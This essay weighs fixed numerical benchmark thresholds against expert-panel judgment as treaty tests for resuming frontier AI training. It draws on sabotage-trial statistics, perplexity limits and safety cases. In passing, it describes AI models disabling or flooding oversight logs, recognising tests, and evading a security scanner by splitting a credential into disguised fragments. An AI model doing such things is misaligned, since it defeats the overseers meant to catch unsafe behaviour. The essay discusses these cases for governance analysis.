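# Quantitative benchmark thresholds versus expert judgment as tests for resuming AI training

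## What a resumption test is and the two ways to write one

A resumption test is a condition that a state or company must meet before it may restart frontier AI training after a halt. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Developers train these systems by running enormous amounts of computation over data to adjust billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. They count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A treaty or national law can halt some or all of this training, and developers can also halt their own training runs, as some did in 2026.

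In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft of a treaty halting large AI training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far beyond human ability as an extinction risk. Under their draft, states would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training at a scale developers had already reached. It would last as long as AI development stays catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades.

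Somebody has to establish that the danger has passed, and existing treaties offer little help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. A halt with no resumption test can still end because it expires on a fixed date, the parties renegotiate it, or a major power withdraws, whether or not training has become safe.

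A test can also let training resume in stages. Finke pictures a series of increases in the permitted amount of computation, each with its own condition.

### One clause, written twice

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its drafters have reached the article on restarting. They might write:

> A Party may resume training above 10²⁴ FLOP once its most capable existing model has completed 1,000 trials of the Annex A sabotage evaluation and failed no more than one.

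Or they might write:

> A Party may resume training above 10²⁴ FLOP once a panel of nine specialists, whom the Parties appoint under Annex B, finds that this training poses an acceptable risk.

Both texts are hypothetical. The first is the numerical clause from here on, and the second is the panel clause.

The sabotage evaluation in Annex A is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. In each trial, the model gets a realistic task, such as repairing a program, and an opportunity to do something its instructions forbid, such as switching off the log that its overseers read. The model fails the trial if it takes the opportunity.

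Lawyers would call the numerical clause a rule and the panel clause a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule because a driver can know what it requires before setting out. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather.

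Campaigners and treaty drafters have so far written their exit conditions as standards. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of a statement against superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Its signatories want a ban to stay until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. They don't specify who would measure the scientific consensus. Under *Article IV* of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency would decide. It could pause a worrying training run "until they deem it safe", and if a state discovered a run above the legal limit, that run could restart only with the agency's approval. This is close to the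 panel clause, with an agency in place of the nine specialists.

Both hypothetical clauses have to be applied before the model that matters most has been trained. The numerical clause relies on measurements of its predecessor, and the parties have to hope that the results carry over to the more capable model. The specialists can take the difference between the two models into account, but they have no direct evidence about the future one either.

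### Three choices inside one clause

The two clauses differ in when the content of the test becomes fixed, whether it is stated in numbers or in words, and who decides. They illustrate the contrast clearly, but because all three things differ at once, comparing the clauses can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Drafters can make each choice independently, though people who argue about "numbers versus experts" tend to treat the three as a single choice.

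In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow treats how detailed a law is and when someone supplies that detail as separate characteristics. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) likewise separate how specific a requirement is from who gets to specify it in *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate frontier AI. They place requirements on a spectrum, with "AI systems should be safe and secure" near one end and a prescribed training method near the other.

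The table mixes the choices in several ways. All six are possible resumption tests.

| How training restarts | When the content becomes fixed | Form | Whose judgment matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores 1,000 trials; 0 or 1 failures is a pass | Before the test | Number | The drafters, who chose the pass mark |
| Specialists read the 1,000 records and count the failures; 0 or 1 is a pass | Mostly before the test | Number | The drafters, then the specialists who apply their number |
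| Specialists choose a pass mark during negotiations, and the drafters copy it into the treaty | Before the test | Number | The specialists, in advance |
| Specialists estimate the probability of catastrophe and decide whether it is low enough | After the evidence is in | Number | The specialists |
| Inspectors confirm that each developer keeps its models on computers with no outside connection | Before the inspection | Words | The drafters, then the inspectors |
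| Specialists find that training can proceed at acceptable risk | After the evidence is in | Words | The specialists |

A panel can apply a numeric threshold, and the threshold can itself be based on expert judgment. The 10²⁴ limit is an example of such a threshold. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because they thought the consequences of a high one would be much worse. A state checking compliance would only need to add up operations, but the limit rests on a few researchers' guess about an unknown quantity. Article IV would also let a technical secretariat change the limits after the treaty takes effect, so experts would still have discretion.

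Counting failures can also require judgment. Suppose a model in the sabotage evaluation begins to disable the log, then reverses itself and reports what it did. If Annex A doesn't cover this case, whoever scores the trial has to decide whether it counts as a failure, and with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, a single such case can decide the result.

The probability estimate in the table comes from Finke, who considers asking an expert council how likely human extinction is over, say, the next 25 years. The council could answer with a number, which would make the test superficially resemble the numerical clause. The test would still be a standard unless the treaty had fixed in advance both the highest acceptable probability and the way to calculate it.

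When comparing the tests, it helps to ask which choice causes a given fault. For example, vague wording is not a reason to reject panels as such, and a badly chosen pass mark might reflect poor judgment by the people who chose it.

### Trigger thresholds and exit thresholds

A trigger threshold is a measured level, usually of capability, at which a halt or a review begins. An exit threshold is a measured level, usually of safety, at which a halt ends. Triggers have received most of the attention. The industry brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) covers limits on training computation, specific capabilities and estimated risk (the probability of a harm combined with its size). Each limit marks a point at which a developer should investigate further or add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation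 METR, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards for it are in place. Such a commitment implies that the halt ends once the safeguards are in place, but someone still has to judge whether they are good enough.

The MIRI draft sets a numerical threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for restricting AI training, but the conditions it suggests for resuming training require judgment. They include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) and an "established consensus" that the methods work.

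The capability threshold that stops training cannot also be the test for resuming it, because a model does not lose a capability during a pause. If a developer stops because its model can help design a pathogen, the test for resuming has to depend on something else, such as safeguards that prevent the model from using that ability, or evidence that the model will not use it.

Evidence that a model is safe is harder to get than evidence that it is capable. One success is enough to show that a model can do something. If it breaks into a secure server once under fair conditions, it has that ability, no matter how many other attempts fail. But a model that passes a thousand safety trials could still fail the next one.

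Sampling can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but a low limit takes many trials. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 trials on average, and each trial is independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. Testers therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and about three million to rule out a rate of one in a million. Rates this small can matter, since a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks will fail about 1,000 times in a million.

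The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the work the model will later do, which is the weaker assumption. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that small changes in a test's wording can shift scores significantly and that nobody can anticipate every harmful scenario. They cite a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Finke describes a case in which testers spent a cumulative 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected system. They succeeded in many cases, but no tester managed it on all ten test questions. In a later open challenge on the same system, several participants found strategies within five days that worked on all ten.

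A capability test can support safety in one way, by showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that danger, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that cannot write a working cyberattack will not launch one. This argument seems right for weak models, and many developers have relied on it to argue that their models are safe. It is of little help after a halt that began because models had become capable.

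### Wrongful resumption and wrongful delay

A resumption test can lead to wrongful resumption, which means restarting training when it is unsafe, or wrongful delay, which means keeping the halt in force when training would have been safe. If the test is a numerical threshold, one can calculate how the choice of pass mark divides errors between the two types.

If, for example, the parties would accept a true failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000, a model with a true rate of 1 in 500 should not pass the test, and a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 should.

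| Pass mark | Chance that the model with 2 failures per 1,000 passes | Chance that the model with 1 failure per 2,000 does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 41% | 9% |
| No failures in 1,000 trials | 14% | 39% |
| At most 10 failures in 10,000 trials | 1% | 1% |

Under the original clause, the worse model passes about two times in five. A stricter pass mark makes this much less likely, but the better model then fails about two times in five. Running ten times as many trials reduces both errors. But if the sabotage evaluation misses the dangerous behaviour altogether, extra trials only make the parties more confident in a wrong answer. A panel faces the same trade-off between the two errors whenever it decides what "acceptable" means, though it may never quantify it.

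The right balance between the two errors depends on how much loss each causes. Let p be the probability that training is unsafe, R the loss from wrongful resumption, and D the loss from wrongful delay until the next decision. The expected loss is pR from restarting and (1 − p)D from waiting, so waiting is better whenever p is above D/(R + D). If R is 99 times D, waiting is better whenever p is above 1%.

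Scher and colleagues would put R very high. In their view a failure could permanently disempower humanity, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A wrongful delay, by contrast, leaves everyone alive to take the decision again next year. That asymmetry is the main argument for a demanding test, and it is a strong one for anybody who shares their estimate of the danger. (They write as advocates of a halt. A reader who thinks catastrophe remote will put p far lower, and may reach a different answer with the same formula.)

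Delay also has drawbacks, including some dangers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of beneficial AI capabilities and the cost to industry and financial markets. They also accept that world leaders may one day have to weigh the halt against the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite it. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years, which is why their draft also restricts research. Finke worries that a state outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up, and would therefore let members withdraw at four months' notice. D therefore probably grows as a halt goes on, and a test that is too strict may lead states to abandon the halt before anyone has shown that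 training is safe.

Supporters of the numerical clause and of the panel clause mostly agree that both errors matter, but they disagree about which clause would produce fewer of the worse ones and how much drafting and repeated decision-making each would require. The answer depends largely on whether a benchmark score is still informative once developers have a strong reason to pass, and on how far to trust nine specialists on a question with so little track record. Rival states would also have to agree on the number or on the nine names, a court might have to review the outcome, and someone would need the power to revise the test when the science changes.

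## The case for a fixed numerical test

Halting AI training is expensive, which puts pressure on the people who decide when it may restart. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers stop together whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability, and warn that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 and later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Governments would face similar pressure if they thought a rival was about to overtake them.

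Supporters of a fixed number want the parties to choose it before that pressure builds, while nobody knows whose model it will block. They also expect it to help developers during the halt. Under the numerical clause, a developer can run a practice version of the sabotage evaluation on its own computers. If its model fails 6 trials in 1,000, the developer knows how far the model is from the threshold and can have its researchers work on the causes of those failures. Under the panel clause, the developer has to guess what will persuade nine people.

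Under a fixed numerical test, two failures would also keep a laboratory from resuming training whether it was American or Chinese. An expert panel might reach different findings on identical records and give respectable reasons for both. A state that distrusts the numerical result can ask for the 1,000 records and recount the failures. It can also read a panel's reasons, but it can't check the panel's finding by counting.

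### Why a rule should bind when it seems wrong

These advantages depend on officials following the number even when they disagree with the result. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why they might have good reason to do so. He describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. For example, a restaurant owner who wants to spare customers a nuisance puts up a sign that says "No dogs". The sign excludes a guide dog that would bother nobody, but not a customer who shouts. All rules make both kinds of error because they use a feature that usually accompanies a problem as a substitute for the problem itself. But if a waiter may ignore the sign whenever a dog looks quiet, the waiter is deciding who is a nuisance, and the sign serves no purpose.

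Suppose a model fails two trials in 1,000, and everyone believes the second failure was a fluke. The purpose of the numerical clause seems to favour restarting. Schauer argues that a rule only makes a difference in cases like this one. Officials who follow it will sometimes get a case wrong that they could have got right. They accept this because they would make worse mistakes if they trusted themselves to spot the exceptions.

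Whether a power to override the test would do more good than harm depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 100 models fail the test over the life of a treaty and that 10 of them are in fact safe to build on. Officials with the power to override the test release 9 of those 10, preventing nine wrongful delays, but they also release 5 of the 90 unsafe models, causing five wrongful resumptions. If the two errors are equally bad, the power to override was worth having. If a wrongful resumption is 99 times as bad, as in the example in the previous section, the officials prevented 9 units of loss and caused 495. To break even, they could release only about 1 in 1,000 of the unsafe models, and officials under pressure to restart are unlikely to be that accurate.

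The argument supports a strict fail better than a strict pass. If the model passes with no failures, but the testers then read in its reasoning that it had recognised the evaluation, the numerical clause still lets training resume. Officials who then want to keep the halt in force are resisting the commercial pressure, so there is less reason to limit their discretion. There is still some reason to do so. Alaga and Schuett note that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and they would have the same motive for prolonging one. Schauer himself allows that a rule can give way when the reasons against following it are exceptionally strong.

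He is also unconvinced by the claim that rules are fairer. Rules work by ignoring differences between cases, so they often treat unlike cases alike. Two laboratories with two failures each, for example, could have very different models.

### Proposals to fix the conditions in advance

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models. Other developers are told of the result and stop similar work. The first developer then investigates the capability and adds precautions, and everyone resumes only when the relevant models reach certain safety thresholds. Unlike a general moratorium, this pause depends on test results. It appeals to developers because they lose time only when there is evidence of danger, and they can shorten the pause by doing the safety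 work.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for resuming training than for stopping it, with a harder and more varied set of evaluations, but they give no figures for either threshold. They also expect the decision to resume to require a "holistic evaluation of each case" and some discretion for the decision-maker, so their proposal is closer to the panel clause.

Their discussion of who should run the tests offers more support for numerical thresholds. They consider four versions of the scheme and find one particularly promising, in which a single auditor gives every developer the same evaluations with the same thresholds. They think developers may refuse to give an auditor this much power if it has to make subjective judgments, and may join only if the evaluations are sufficiently objective and their main competitors join too. A company might therefore accept a threshold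 it disagrees with because it trusts the auditor's discretion even less.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a related case in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that speed up AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that such a pause would need rules on what lifts it and who oversees it. These arguments support settling the conditions beforehand, but negotiators could state those conditions in either words or numbers.

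A public call for restraint does not bind the company that makes it. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic says in its stock-market listing filing that its call to pace the frontier does not describe its own development or release timelines.

### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI came closer to naming a number in November 2026. On the 22nd its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which he argues that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, then over N tokens

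perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The quantity inside the exponential is the average negative log-likelihood per token, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that averages 2.0 nats has a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.39, so its uncertainty is about that of a choice among 7.39 equally likely tokens. At 1.9 nats the perplexity is 6.69. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers to go below some value.

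Pachocki reports log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal codebase, a measure the company uses to track pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The second column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
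| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make productive use of written reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, which he cannot specify |

He favors perplexity because developers have kept tracking it while replacing benchmarks that models had saturated, and new capabilities have kept appearing as it fell. He also expects AI systems to start improving pretraining methods, possibly leading to a rapid series of advances as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done. It would also reflect efficiency gains that a limit on computation misses, since a better model trained with the same 10²⁴ FLOP has a lower perplexity.

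Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. First, developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Even on identical text, scores depend on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they score 0.80 and 1.00 nats per token. The difference in tokenization alone produces a gap about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models.

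Labs can get around this. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, and thezvi points out that the score is directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Microsoft used the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called that access a special case and suggested measuring bits per byte in future. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both models in the example about 0.29.

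Perplexity has a second weakness, which seems more serious for anyone who wants to use it as a limit. It leaves out gains made after pretraining, such as those from letting a model reason at length before it answers. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might not have stopped anything in that time. This is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

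He also grants that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable score is 0.60, but a third if it is 0.50. Equal steps in the limit might therefore allow very unequal steps in capability.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They support using perplexity to set the thresholds. Their criterion for passing the first threshold is monitorability, or how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning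 and actions. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Perplexity would therefore determine when developers must stop, and monitorability when they may resume. Like other measures of capability, perplexity could not also be the test for resuming. OpenAI attaches no figure to monitorability, so the most prominent numerical proposal to date has no numerical test for resuming training. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They accept, in a passage that Mint quotes in *'People must remain in control of future'*, that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

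### What a numerical exit threshold needs

Testers could conceivably measure monitorability with a number. For example, they could plant acts of sabotage in the records of a model's work and count how many the overseers miss. Whatever the testers count, the parties still have to decide how much a good result proves.

The earlier calculation, in which ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 took 2,995 clean trials, generalizes to other rates. After n clean trials, the upper limit p on the failure rate at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, that limit is about 3/n. So at 95% confidence, 300 clean trials show a failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 show one below 0.01%. By the same calculation, overseers who catch all of 300 planted acts miss fewer than 1 in 100 acts of that kind, at 95% confidence.

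A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The numerical clause permits one failure in 1,000 trials, so passing with one failure shows only that a model's failure rate is below about 4.7 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 1,000. A good clause has to state the failure rate it is meant to establish and the confidence level, and derive the number of trials from them.

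The numerical clause also has to limit retakes. A model whose true failure rate is 2 in 1,000 has a 41% chance of passing the clause's 1,000-trial test. If the developer can run the test five times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 93%.

The trials need to be secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass them. They should therefore be held by a custodian that is not one of the companies taking the test. OpenAI's perplexity figures, for example, rest on a private dataset that OpenAI controls, which would be awkward in a treaty. The custodian also needs enough different scenarios. If it builds 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the model behaves the same way in every run of a scenario, the trials carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

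Finally, the clause has to say how hard the testers must try. A model with little time to reason and no tools may look harmless because it cannot do much, and a clean record against lazy testers is worth very little. With these parts in place, the numerical clause might read:

> A Party may resume training above 10²⁴ FLOP once its most capable existing model has completed 4,800 different sabotage trials and failed no more than one. This result shows with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An independent Custodian shall write the trials, keep them secret, and give the model the same tools and reasoning time that the Party's own staff give it. The model must also withstand 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers to make it fail. A Party whose model does not pass may try again after six months, on new trials.

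This is much harder to pass by luck. The model with 2 failures per 1,000 now passes less than once in 1,000 attempts. But a model that fails once in 2,000 trials, twice as good as the clause requires, passes only 31% of the time. A developer would want a model about ten times better than the limit, which would pass 92% of the time. The parties can reduce how often acceptable models fail the test by paying for more trials.

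### How low a failure rate testing can show

Software engineers ran into the limits of this method decades ago, when they wanted to use computers to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers failure rates of around one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n calculation, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show such a rate. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

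Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by combining several programs that different teams wrote for the same job. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, all three fail together once in a billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can establish independence without testing the combination for just as long, because even a rare shared fault would cause most of the joint failures. The same objection applies to a model under a monitor. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses one misdeed in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one undetected misdeed in a million tasks. But the model might misbehave mainly where it predicts the monitor will miss it. Testers would still need about three million clean trials to show the combined rate directly.

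A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so three million short trials may be feasible, but it would be much harder to run that many trials that each imitate a month-long research project.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that if testers know only that a program has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For trials, if every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, the chance that n clean trials will be followed by m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 clean trials, the chance of another 30,000 is therefore about 50%, and a widely used model could complete that many tasks in minutes.

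A numerical test can still exclude a model that fails once in 100 or 1,000 trials, and those may be the models that a government under pressure would be tempted to approve. For much rarer failures, the parties would need another basis for confidence, such as an understanding of how the model works. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence about software, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, could justify claims of such extreme reliability either.

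## The case for leaving the decision to an expert panel

If testing alone can't show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, somebody has to weigh the other evidence. Supporters of the panel clause think specialists could do this better than any formula available today, because nobody yet knows which measurements track safety. If the treaty instead fixes a numerical threshold now, and researchers later discover that the sabotage evaluation measures the wrong thing, a developer that passes it can still restart training until the parties amend the treaty.

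A panel can act on the discovery at once. It can also consider evidence that the drafters never thought of, such as interviews with the staff who trained the model, and it can answer that it doesn't know. The numerical clause gives a pass or a fail even when nobody understands the model well enough to say. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody currently knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including regulators and international standards bodies. A panel that agreed could keep the halt in force for that reason alone. (Their view is also a reason to doubt any panel that claims to know.)

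### Failures that no test anticipated

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, which then split the credential into two disguised fragments so that it never appeared whole. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A treaty that listed only the old evaluations would not have covered these failures.

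The earlier calculation about overriding a test covered models that fail it. Suppose instead that 100 models pass, and that 10 of them are unsafe in a way the test can't detect. A panel that reads all the evidence stops 6 of the 10, but also stops 18 of the 90 safe ones. If a wrongful resumption is again 99 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe model, the panel prevents 594 units of loss and causes 18. The panel would be worth having even if it stopped only one unsafe model, because that alone would prevent 99 units.

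This is a strong argument for letting a panel refuse a model that has passed the test. Anyone who also wants the panel to be able to approve a model that has failed must argue that the test is too poor a guide to safety for a failure to be decisive.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a brake test

In *Science, Standards, Laws*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball quotes an American safety standard that requires a light vehicle to make five stops from 60 miles per hour, slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second, and then ten such stops in a second test. He thinks no one can yet write technical standards of this kind for AI, because researchers don't know enough about how people will use models, how models fail, or how they work inside. He expects that progress in alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) will have to come first.

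Engineers know that repeated braking heats the brakes and that heat weakens them, so they know what a test of ten stops in a row can reveal. Nobody has a comparable theory that links the results of 1,000 sabotage trials to how a more capable successor model would behave.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found a similar gap in developers' own policies. She focused on the first version of Anthropic's safety framework and argued that specific quantitative thresholds lacked rigorous justification. She asked whether a measurement is valid, meaning it accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure. A clause can set the right sample size and confidence level and still use an invalid measurement.

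Ball wants scientific research to lead to standards and standards to lead to laws, and he doubts that lawmakers should act before the standards exist. He doesn't recommend a panel. But once a halt is in force, its parties need some way to decide when to end it, whether or not the science is ready. His argument therefore supports the panel clause only if specialists can judge safety before they can write down how to measure it.

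### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles. They worry that detailed rules would quickly go out of date and encourage developers to tick boxes. Some requirements could still be specific rules from the start, and the approach should probably become more rule-based over time. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' capacity.

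They base this advice on seven assumptions, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those are disputed. They were writing about ordinary regulation, and a halt to training would change some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | What a halt might change |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | They should change more slowly if the halt works |
| Many safety practices are still immature | Practices may mature if safety research continues |
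| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Outside researchers could do more if they had access to the models |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | The difference grows, because every month of delay costs money |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | A panel brings expertise, but still needs access |
| Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Little; the panel clause depends on this |
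| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | This becomes harder when all their frontier training is waiting on one decision |

The case for a panel is therefore strongest early in a halt. After ten years of successful safety research, the same reasoning could favour a much more specific test.

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite argues that detailed rules give people more certainty in simple, stable fields, but that principles can give more when the activity is complex and changing and large economic interests are involved. Companies with a lot of money at stake can pay people to find gaps between the rules. If Annex A forbids a model to switch off its log, for example, a developer might argue that a model passed even though it flooded the log with junk. Drafters can add a rule against flooding, but then someone will look for the next gap. A panel that asks whether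 the model evaded oversight doesn't need a new rule for each trick.

Frontier AI meets all of Braithwaite's conditions. Still, a principle is predictable only if the people who apply it understand it in much the same way, and specialists from rival states may disagree on what "acceptable risk" means.

### Scientific consensus and public consent

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its resumption test is purely a standard, with two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, and no numerical threshold. Both conditions are necessary for ending the prohibition, but the wording doesn't guarantee that meeting them would end it. According to Hardin, the initial signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Such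 a varied group seems very unlikely to agree on a pass mark. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, since it simply required adequate safety measures.

A panel could stand in for the first condition, though a 5–4 vote would hardly show a broad consensus. It couldn't supply the second. Specialists may be better than other people at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority over how much risk everyone else should bear. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders hold a related view, that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. A treaty could have legislatures set the highest acceptable risk and a panel decide whether a training run exceeds it.

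### Safety cases and OpenAI's three vetoes

In several dangerous industries, a panel judges a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the company explains how its system meets it. Feakins and colleagues therefore object to proposals to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards.

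They also criticise AI researchers for arguing that a model is safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. A panel can examine those earlier decisions, while the numerical clause depends only on the finished model's scores.

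OpenAI moved towards this approach in September 2026, while it had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured set of safety documents, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Several senior people would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the reviewers as the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

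Some of the guidelines are closer to rules. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now requires an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent.

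OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms an earlier decision. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the method works for advanced AI at all. Safety engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, and both steps are hard when a model can escape its test environment. A panel would face this problem too, because it would be judging arguments built with the same method.

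### What a panel's mandate has to settle

The panel clause as first written leaves out most of what would determine the panel's decisions, including its membership. If the United States and China each choose four specialists and jointly choose the ninth, that person may decide every close vote. If all nine are machine-learning researchers, they may miss weaknesses that a computer-security specialist would notice.

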